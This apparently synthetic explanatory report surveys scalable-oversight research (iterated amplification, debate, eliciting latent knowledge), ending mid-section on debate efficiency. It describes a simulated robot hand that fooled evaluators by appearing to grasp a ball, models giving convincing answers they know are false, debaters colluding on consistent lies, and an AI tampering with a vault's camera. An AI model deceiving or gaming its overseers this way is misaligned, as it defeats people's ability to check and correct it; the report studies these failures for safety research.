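# Iterated amplification, debate and the limits of human judgement for learning what an AI model knows

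## Training on human judgement, and what it means for a model to know something

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge well unaided. Researchers at OpenAI described both in 2018 papers. In each, a person judges a model's answers with help from AI, and the model learns from that judgement. The methods matter most when a model has worked out something that the people training it have missed. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way would report what it had worked out or give the answer those people expect.

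### Training from human feedback

A neural network learns when a training program adjusts the numbers inside it, in small steps, so that its outputs score better on some measure. In the board game Go, that measure can be whether the network won, which the rules determine. Developers have no such rules for deciding whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is sound, so they ask people to judge.

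Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), scaled this idea up to large networks. They trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games, but the procedure carries over to a language model, a network that produces text:

1. The model answers a request, usually more than once.
2. A person compares two of the answers and marks the better one, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them.
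3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by giving each answer a number.
4. The training program adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher numbers from the reward model. Fresh answers then go to the person, and the cycle repeats.

In the 2017 experiments, people compared video clips of one or two seconds. Let R1 and R2 be the total rewards that the reward model gives to the first and second clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)). This is 50 per cent when the totals are equal, about 73 per cent when R1 is higher by 1, and about 88 per cent when R1 is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's recorded choices as likely as possible. The researchers also allowed for a ten per cent chance that the person had answered at random, since people make mistakes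 even when the difference is obvious.

The method's appeal is that it needs little human feedback. People gave feedback on less than one per cent of what the programs did, and the reward model supplied the feedback for the rest. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Developers have since used this training, or variants of it, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude, according to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025). Many now have another AI system make some of the comparisons. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation.

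None of the four steps checks whether an answer is right. The reward model predicts approval, which depends on how an answer looks to the person comparing it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a public account of the same research, states that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct. In one example, the researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball without touching it. Evaluators approved, so the training reinforced the behaviour. This could happen without any intent on the robot's part. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which fixed this particular problem. The fix was easy because someone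 had noticed the problem and the missing information was simple to supply.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep the training signal accurate when a task is too hard for a person to judge alone. The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, who supplies that signal. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues focused on making good use of limited human attention. By 2022, the emphasis had shifted, with Bowman and colleagues writing about systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

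*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is the standard source for iterated amplification. In this method, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives the parts to copies of the current model, and the model learns to match the combined result. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is the standard source for debate, in which two models argue before a human judge and each earns reward for winning.

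Iterated amplification and debate both rest on the hope that a judgement too large for one person can be broken into pieces that a person can check. The Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate*, a set of slides on the two methods, breaks the task of securing a large computer network into smaller questions, ending with whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. In both methods, the reward still comes from human acceptance or a learned imitation of it.

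### What a model knows

Researchers in this field say that a network "knows" something in a fairly narrow sense that implies nothing about consciousness. That sense comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check.

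*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the running example of a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and one part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. People watch the forecast and approve plans that seem to end with the diamond in place. Suppose one plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond on its pedestal because its calculations take the swap into account. Someone then asks whether the diamond is still in the room, and the model answers yes.

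Christiano and colleagues would say that this model knows better than the wrong answer it gives. The question is plain and concerns a concrete fact, and a model that can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms has what it needs to understand it. The model's forecast also depends on the swap.

An appendix to the ELK report tightens the condition about predictions. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track the fact, and this tracking must be part of why the model predicts well, so a trace of the fact that the network doesn't use would not count. In the case at hand, the model's output must also score better given what is actually true than it would have if the model's stated answer had been correct.

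The report offers these criteria as strong evidence of knowledge, not as a definition. It acknowledges that they cannot be tested on an arbitrary network, and that whether a model "really knew" is ultimately a matter of human judgement. This matters little for the thought experiments, because hardly anyone would dispute the case of the fake diamond. The difficulty with a real model is practical, because someone has to find the relevant feature among billions of numbers before anyone can show that the model knew.

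### True, honest and convincing answers

An answer is true if it matches the world, honest if it matches what the model knows (in the sense just described), and convincing if the overseer accepts it. On easy questions, an answer with one of these properties usually has the others, so human feedback works on them.

On hard questions, an answer can be true, honest or convincing without being all three. If the predictor knows that the diamond on the pedestal is a fake, "yes, the diamond is still there" is convincing but neither true nor honest. If a thief had fooled the predictor too, the same answer would be honest and convincing but false, and the fault would lie in the model's abilities. A model can give a true answer without being honest, by working out what the overseer would conclude and repeating it when the overseer happens to be right. A true and honest answer can also fail to convince.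 A warning that the diamond on the screen is a fake may look like a malfunction to a person who can see nothing wrong, and a reward model trained on that person's choices will learn to score such warnings lower.

The worrying combination is the convincing answer that the model knows to be false. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's research strategy, use it as their example of misalignment: an AI system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny although it knows that they are incorrect. (They use "know" more broadly than the ELK report does, and include a bias that a model has picked up as a kind of instinct.)

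Irving and colleagues conceded that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. For debate, they considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. They rejected this because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the debaters could collude on lies that fit together.

### Three gaps between overseer and model

An overseer may accept a false answer because they lack the model's information, computing power or concepts. These three categories are this report's own, and published work uses others. Lang and Forré, for instance, distinguish evaluators who cannot see everything the system did from evaluators who can see it all but cannot judge it, for example because they cannot tell whether a proof is correct.

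In an information gap, the model has seen facts or data that the overseer has not. For example, the seller of a house may know about damp behind the new wallpaper when the buyer does not. The robot hand is another example, because the video lacked depth information, which the white lines supplied. Argument is a poor substitute for a fact that cannot be shown to the overseer. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

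In a computation gap, the overseer has the same facts as the model but not enough time to carry out the reasoning. For example, a head teacher may have every pupil's choice of subjects and a list of rooms, but checking a colleague's claim that no timetable can avoid a clash could take weeks by hand. A mathematician faces much the same problem with a proof that runs to thousands of pages.

In a concept gap, the model predicts well using ideas that the overseer does not have. An old sailor might expect a squall within the hour because of a pattern of cloud that a passenger has no name for. The passenger sees the same sky but knows of no calculation that would give the same forecast. The sailor can at least try to teach the pattern, whereas a network may be unable to put its ideas into words. The usual example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Shah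 and colleagues credit it with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. The ELK report suggests that a model able to explain why a particular protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only predicts the fold.

A question can stay simple even when the model uses concepts that people lack. The passenger understands what it means for a squall to arrive. In one of the ELK report's cases, the vault's AI defeats the sensors by exploiting a fact about transistors that rests on physics no human understands. People could not follow the method, but "has something tampered with the camera?" would still have a plain answer. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions of this sort. They set aside questions whose own concepts are faulty, such as whether miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease, caused an illness that the model attributes to a virus.

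More data will close an information gap and more helpers may close a computation gap, but neither is enough for an overseer who lacks the concept. It therefore matters which gap a result addresses, and the theory of scalable oversight has dealt mostly with computation. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think this emphasis is mistaken. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard model of computation (a quantum one, if necessary) can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If the thesis holds, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the very hard problems that the theory uses as models. They argue that when a system such as AlphaFold seems to solve a problem of that kind, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

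This is a good objection to proofs that assume the model has unlimited computing power. The computation gap remains, because a fast machine can efficiently do far more than a person can in an afternoon. But if AI's main advantage is what it has learned, a theorem about computation gives limited reassurance. The model may have learned a fact that people could understand once told, which is an information gap, or something that can't be expressed in human terms.

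Researchers disagree about whether assisted human judgement is good enough. Some think it can be. Christiano and colleagues hoped amplification would produce a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human expert, and Irving and colleagues expected well-played debate to yield honest information far beyond the judge's own abilities. The ELK report, which shares its first author with the amplification paper, argues that, at least in the worst case, both methods would leave the problem unsolved even if all their other difficulties were resolved. Others think assisted judgement only needs to be good enough for a time. Shah and colleagues plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful systems to later work.

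## The case for amplification: a divided task can keep the overseer as well informed as the model

In iterated amplification, copies of the model being trained help the person who oversees it. This is mainly a remedy for the computation gap. If the help improves as fast as the model does, the model should never know much more than its overseer.

### How the training works

In the version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018, one cycle of training runs roughly as follows:

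1. A person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help. A copy of the current model answers it. The person may ask several of these, each in the light of the answers so far.
2. The person uses the copies' answers to write an answer to the original question.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that it gives the person's answer when it sees only the original question. The improved model supplies the copies for the next cycle.

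*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* calls the last step distillation because it condenses the work of a slow team into one fast model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the cycle as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering questions with access to M.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and the model learns those answers in turn. The person working with copies of the model stays a little ahead of the model alone, so the answers the model learns from keep improving as it does.

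A neural network needs far more examples than one person can produce. The 2018 design therefore adds a second network that learns from records of the person's sessions to choose subquestions and combine answers as the person does. This second network does most of the person's work during training, but the person still has to supply new sessions because the copies' answers change as the model improves.

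Christiano and colleagues illustrate the splitting with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport, say a tram line and a network of bus lanes. The person first splits the choice into three questions: how useful each design would be, what it would cost, and what could go wrong. The person then splits the question about cost into the costs of construction and maintenance, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later.

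These invented figures illustrate how the answers are combined. Copies of the model estimate that the trams would cost 900 million to build and 20 million a year to maintain, compared with 300 million and 50 million for the buses. Without discounting, the thirty-year totals are 1,500 million for the trams and 1,800 million for the buses, so the trams are cheaper. If the person discounts later costs at 5 per cent a year, the totals fall to about 1,210 million and 1,070 million, and the buses are cheaper. The result goes up to the first level, where the person considers it alongside the answers on usefulness and risk.

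Nobody has to build this whole tree at once. When the model can estimate construction and maintenance costs, the person can combine them into a total. Once the model learns to give totals directly, the person can ask for one in a single question. The finished model doesn't have to follow the tree, and may have found a quicker way to handle the problem as a whole.

### Where human judgement enters

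The person's judgement affects the answer both when they split the question and when they combine the results. If they never ask whether the tram line crosses a flood plain, the final answer may well leave it out. When they combine the costs, their choice of discount rate decides which design looks cheaper. No outside measure corrects either decision. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess, also learned from a stronger version of its own play, but the rules of the game determined who had won. In amplification, a good answer is defined only by how the person splits questions and combines the results.

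The cycle described above trains the model to imitate the person's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reward instead. The person, helped by copies of the model, would then compare the model's finished answers, as in ordinary training from human feedback. This adds a third judgement and changes which answers are rewarded. Imitation gives the model no reason to produce an argument that the assisted person would never have written, but training on reward favours any answer that person prefers, including one that exploits a flaw they fail to notice.

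Imitation has its own weakness, because no network copies a person exactly. A robot arm that almost copies someone lifting a glass may still miss it. Exact imitation can also take more skill than the task itself, just as forging a painter's style can be harder than painting a good picture. Christiano did not think perfect imitation was plausible. He wanted the overseer to be smarter than the model and to see some of the model's internal workings, so that it could notice harmful side effects in the model's proposals.

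### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing puzzles. Each puzzle gave the model a set of facts and asked questions about them:

- where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle;
- what value a variable has when its definition depends on a chain of other variables;
- what a function adds up to over all the inputs that match a pattern;
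- how long the shortest path is between two points in a network;
- which label belongs to the group that contains a given point.

In the shuffling puzzle, for example, one can find where item 9 stands after 40 shuffles by asking where it stands after 20, and then where an item in that position would stand after another 20. Each of those questions splits the same way, until only single shuffles remain.

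In place of a human, a hand-written program chose how to split each question and combined the answers, and a network learned to imitate the program. The smallest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, always received the correct answer.

The researchers also trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers to the full questions. Amplification solved all five puzzles, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question compared with direct training. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers to the full questions, whereas amplification needed none and used only between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions.

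This was good evidence that the cycle can be stable even though the model learns from answers that its own earlier versions helped to produce. Errors accumulated a little from level to level, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers from the level below. But every puzzle came with a known way to split it, and the researchers acknowledged that the experiment gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world problems.

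### HCH

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised picture of where this training might lead. In it, a person called Hannah has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. When she consults it, she is in effect consulting another Hannah, who can consult others, and so on down a tree of people who each answer one question with help from those below. Yudkowsky, later a critic of amplification, suggested the recursive acronym. Christiano's essay *Humans Consulting HCH* proposes the tree as the best precise model so far of a human's "enlightened judgment", though a problematic one.

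A trained model can only approximate HCH. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that an unlimited tree could play perfect chess by having each person hand every possible move to someone else to explore. No network of practical size could reproduce that search. Distillation works when there is a shorter way to reach the answer, as there is for many problems but not all.

HCH also depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones whose answers settle the original. If this fails at some level of difficulty, the model may stop improving there. Even if a good split exists, the person might not be clever enough to find it.

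### Ascription universality

A model trained on vast data may have learned something that nobody in the tree was ever taught, however many people it contains. Christiano's strongest reason for hoping that amplification could reach such knowledge is a condition that *Towards formalizing universality* calls ascription universality. An overseer A meets this condition if A is at least as well informed as any sufficiently simple computation C that it might have to oversee.

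We can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions, or may not answer them honestly. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to C based on its behaviour. For example, if a chess program sacrifices its queen, we might say it believes that the sacrifice wins. A must be better informed than C under every such interpretation, provided that the method of interpretation does not do the difficult computation itself.

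Christiano states the comparison as an equation:

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

Here X is some quantity, E1[X] is A's estimate of it and E2[X] is C's. The outer E is the expectation of whoever must decide whether to trust A, such as the engineers who built the system, and Φ is something they learn about what A and C believe. The condition requires the equation to hold for every bounded X and every suitably simple Φ, which means that after learning Φ, the engineers' own best estimate of X should equal the estimate they expect A to give.

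The vault example from the ELK report shows how demanding the condition is. Let X be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not. Suppose the engineers learn that A's estimate is 0.9 and C's is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.9, so the engineers' estimate must also be 0.9, and they must give C's estimate no further weight. That would be a mistake if C might have noticed a swap that A missed. The condition therefore holds only if the engineers are confident that A already accounts for everything C has noticed.

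This condition concerns trust, and A can meet it and still be wrong. Christiano thought it impossible to require A to be more accurate than C on every question, since even a well-informed person will sometimes be wrong where a lucky guesser is right. Whether A meets the condition also depends on who is judging. If the engineers know a fact that A does not, A fails in their judgement. No single overseer can keep up with every possible computation, so Christiano lets A grow with C, in the hope that A needs to be only slightly more powerful than C.

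Christiano then asks whether HCH could keep up with particular kinds of reasoning. In the main examples, C searches through many programs for one that correctly predicts the answers to past questions and then uses that program on new questions.

In the first example, the winning program draws a short series of conclusions from general principles, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow the same deductions on the past questions, check how well the principles account for the answers, and use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to believe them. Suppose HCH starts by giving the principles a 1 per cent chance of being true, and they correctly predict ten yes-or-no answers. Guessing would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts, so if luck is the only alternative, the chance that the principles are true rises to about 91 per cent. The starting figure has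 to be low because a search through many programs will turn up some that fit by luck. Once HCH accepts the principles, it can repeat the program's deductions on new questions and reach everything the program concluded.

The second example is harder. The winning program now contains a simulation of the physical world, perhaps atom by atom, and takes its answers from the result. HCH can again conclude from past success that the simulation is accurate. But if the simulated room contains Alice and Bob, the program in some sense has detailed beliefs about both of them, expressed as positions of atoms. HCH needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms to facts about people. HCH would search for one that explains what it already knows about the room. Christiano hoped this search would not be much harder than the search that found the simulation.

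The deduction example involves a computation gap, and the argument for it is convincing as long as HCH can see the data and the principles. The simulation involves a concept gap, since the program does not represent its knowledge in terms people use, and the argument for it depends on the hope that the bridging search would not be too hard. Christiano also discussed a program that gets good predictions from an abstract mathematical procedure with no obvious meaning. He thought a careful reasoner might learn to trust and interpret it, but he called the discussion speculative and said that opaque computations that "just work" worried him most.

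The argument so far concerns an ideal tree. For practical systems, Christiano considered letting the overseer consult the training data, training its helpers alongside C, and using tools for interpreting a network's internal workings. He judged that none of these would plausibly be universal "without some additional mechanisms". Practical systems would also need the ideal tree to be universal, which he expected to require limits on what each person reads, because an arbitrary message could lead even a well-meaning person to behave badly.

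### Whether thinking can be split up

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in 2018 that good thinking may not be possible when it is divided into small pieces. He imagined a succession of people who each work for one day, arriving with a knowledge of arithmetic and bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. None of them would have time to learn the calculus behind Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. Yudkowsky could see them inventing it only by carrying out the steps of some larger program that none of them understood.

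That would defeat the purpose of having people in the tree, because people can apply their good intentions only to what they understand. If everyone copies symbols according to rules, the group may design something dangerous without any member understanding enough to object.

Christiano replied that the plan is to start with weak agents that are not pursuing anything harmful, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding a harmful aim, and repeat. He said this does not assume that well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole, and agreed that a group of well-meaning people could still end up running a harmful process, in which case "we're back to square one". But he expected even people with little time to eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the dispute was about whether thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two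 of them would predict different results.

Amplification needs only a small gain each time a task is split. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that even if ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and have none of the rivalries that hamper human organisations. Yudkowsky's objection, however, is about learning time rather than efficiency. If an idea takes longer to learn than any copy has, it is hard to see how more copies would help.

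### Trials with people and with books

Some early tests used people in place of the model. Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a relay with input from Owain Evans and the research organisation Ought. Goldhaber and Evans describe it in *Solving math problems by relay*. Programmers had ten minutes each to work on a mathematical puzzle that would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone, then passed their notes and code to someone new. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code went uncorrected through a chain of 41 people because nobody had time to both understand the program and find the fault.

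Goldhaber and Evans cautioned that the players were inexperienced and that only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. The players also worked one after another, whereas amplification divides a task into a tree of subtasks. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The relay was probably less efficient than one person working without interruption. But amplification only has to beat a single person with ten minutes, and by that standard four solved problems is a modest success.

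Ought (2020) arranged each argument as a tree. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. However, Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies as low as 55 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

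Some failures looked much like the loss that Yudkowsky feared. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations from the review that called the activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to show this. Ought thought larger trees might help but had not yet tested any.

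A larger study at OpenAI did use models. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed rule divided each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People wrote sample summaries and later compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. The people comparing summaries judged each one against the text it was made from, which at the higher levels was a set of other summaries, so they did not have to read the book. Collecting each judgement on a whole book, without dividing the task, would have cost more than fifty times as much.

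Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others. The best model's summaries were much worse than the human ones on average, though just over 5 per cent of them scored 6 out of 7, a score that some human summaries also received. Scores for whole books were also lower than for any single step, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. Further training on the upper levels did not help.

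In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person checking a higher-level summary would find the proposal in the text it was based on and have no reason to object. Dividing the task made checking easier, but it could also leave the overseer misinformed. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that no passage states, such as a resentment that builds through details too minor to include in a chapter summary. They thought that learning how to split a book, instead of using a fixed rule, might solve some of these problems but perhaps not all.

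GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Later models can read far more, and in newer work models do the splitting themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes code to examine a long text and calls itself on parts of it. The researchers also trained a small model, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, to work this way. The splitting is recursive, much as described in the 2018 paper, but the work tests how well a model handles long inputs and does not use human judgement as the standard.

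When people do judge the parts, the parts may be no more clear-cut than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of assessing whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers. One smaller question might be how much weight to give an experiment on a different model, and experts could well disagree about that. Extra copies of the model would not settle such a disagreement, because in amplification the copies learned their judgement from the same people. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the original question, but how far this holds for safety research is unknown. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats which tasks are worth splitting as an open problem.

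## The case for debate: an equally informed opponent exposes what a speaker hides

In amplification, the person has to think of the right smaller questions. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of a group assessing a job applicant. Nobody in the group wants to discriminate, but the applicant's name sways each part of the assessment, and the error goes uncorrected because nobody thinks to ask about the name. In debate, a second model searches for that question and is rewarded for finding it.

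### The protocol

Irving and colleagues call the two models Alice and Bob. The simplest version of their game has five parts:

1. Alice and Bob both receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the answers and statements and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

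The judge might be instructed to pick whichever debater said "the most useful true thing". One network argues both sides and improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. A reward model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to read only some of the debates. After training, users can simply take the model's opening answer, since the model has learned to open with one it can defend.

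Alice and Bob each choose which answer to defend, and they may choose the same one. In experiments, researchers usually assign one debater a wrong answer to see whether the judge will reject it.

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the debate depends on how long the passport office takes, which the judge can look up.

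The debate never covered beaches, prices or the weather in February. A full comparison would consider all of them, while a debate follows a single line of argument to its end. That only works if a debater who abandons a line of argument loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains why a judge can settle the whole question on one point. The critic was free to attack any part of the argument and chose this one, so if the attack fails, the critic presumably had nothing better. The inference depends on the critic's skill, since a weak critic may have overlooked the real flaw.

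### Lying and refuting a lie

Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. A lawyer checking such a text would have to read all of it with great care. If an opponent as skilled as Moses had pointed out the key phrases, the legislators would have needed to check only those.

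Among humans, an equally informed opponent may not exist or may cost too much. AI developers can create one by copying the model. If Alice has learned enough law to see what a phrase would do, so has her copy, Bob, and he gains by pointing it out. A weaker model would give less protection as an opponent, because Alice could tell lies it couldn't refute.

Even identical networks can follow different lines of thought during a debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal calculations from earlier turns. This would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But Bob might know that Alice is lying and still have nothing to show the judge. In the interview, Irving hoped that tools for reading a network's internal workings could eventually let Bob point to the thought behind Alice's statement.

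### What a limited judge can decide

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes a question and any statements about it and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. For a question of 50 symbols, the square is 2,500 steps, while a method whose work doubles with every extra symbol would need more than a thousand trillion. Polynomial time roughly represents what a judge could manage in practice.

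H can decide more when the debaters are allowed to say more. Here q is the question, x is a statement by Alice, who argues for yes, and y is Bob's reply.

| What H reads | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One statement from Alice | Some x makes H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Some x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
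| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

The second row resembles ordinary human feedback. Filling in a very large sudoku grid is hard, but checking a finished grid is easy, so H can approve a solution it could not have found. In the third row, Alice must find a statement that survives every possible reply. In the last row, H can decide any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One such problem is determining which player can force a win in a game like Go with a limited number of turns. These problems form the class PSPACE, which complexity theorists expect to be much larger than NP.

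Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, which also works with small numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26. Bob asks for the count in each half. Alice's two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one must be wrong. She says 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is right, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice must split that one as well. A few rounds later, Alice claims there are two primes from 89 to 91 and has to name them as 89 and 91. Bob challenges 91, the judge finds that it is 7 times 13, and Alice loses. The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 halvings would be enough.

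This remedies the computation gap, but it assumes perfect play. To choose the right half each time, Bob had to know the true count in every range. That is easy up to 100. For numbers of 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could perform. If Bob could not calculate the counts, he would not know which half to challenge, and Alice's false total might go undetected.

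The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the comparison an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They took it as a sign that the judge need not limit the method. Later designs work with debaters of limited power, but on narrower classes of problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one such design in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, and the later prover-estimator debate is another.

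Training would also have to find perfect play. A beginner can learn which Go opening is better by seeing who wins a match between two masters, but would learn little from a match between two other beginners. Self-play has produced masters at Go, although Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that it settles on the best strategy. They described how two debating models could both learn to be honest and then lose the skill of spotting lies because they no longer meet any, so that one could start lying again and win for a while.

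### The digit experiment

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters, Alice and Bob, saw the whole picture. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The researchers had trained it beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke.

One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total, and could not lie about a pixel's value. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted better. The debaters were search programs, not trained networks. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them. To favour the liar, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the liar as successful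 on that picture if it won any of these games.

They also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. These are the percentages of pictures that the judge got right:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

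The usual summary of the experiment, that debate raised accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge without a debate chose among ten digits and the judge in the last column chose between two. The middle column gives a fairer comparison, since the judge there also chose among all ten. It shows a gain of 15 points with six pixels, even though an adversary picked half of them. The rest of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one digit.

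When the dishonest debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels on the pen stroke, so the honest debater could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment tests an information gap. In their public account of the work, Irving and colleagues described replacing debaters that have abilities the judge lacks with debaters that have knowledge the judge lacks. The judge had already learned the concept of each digit from correctly labelled pictures, and could easily have named most of them if shown the whole image. The judge was not human. The researchers also played an informal game among themselves in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with one pixel each to reveal, and the honest player tended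 to win. Later, larger trials gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent but brought weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings.

### How much the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem allows the judge polynomial time, which could still mean years of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge needs to read. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that the judge must read from the question and the debate so that the honest debater can secure the right verdict whatever the opponent does.

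The main tool in debate is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, her opponent Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step.

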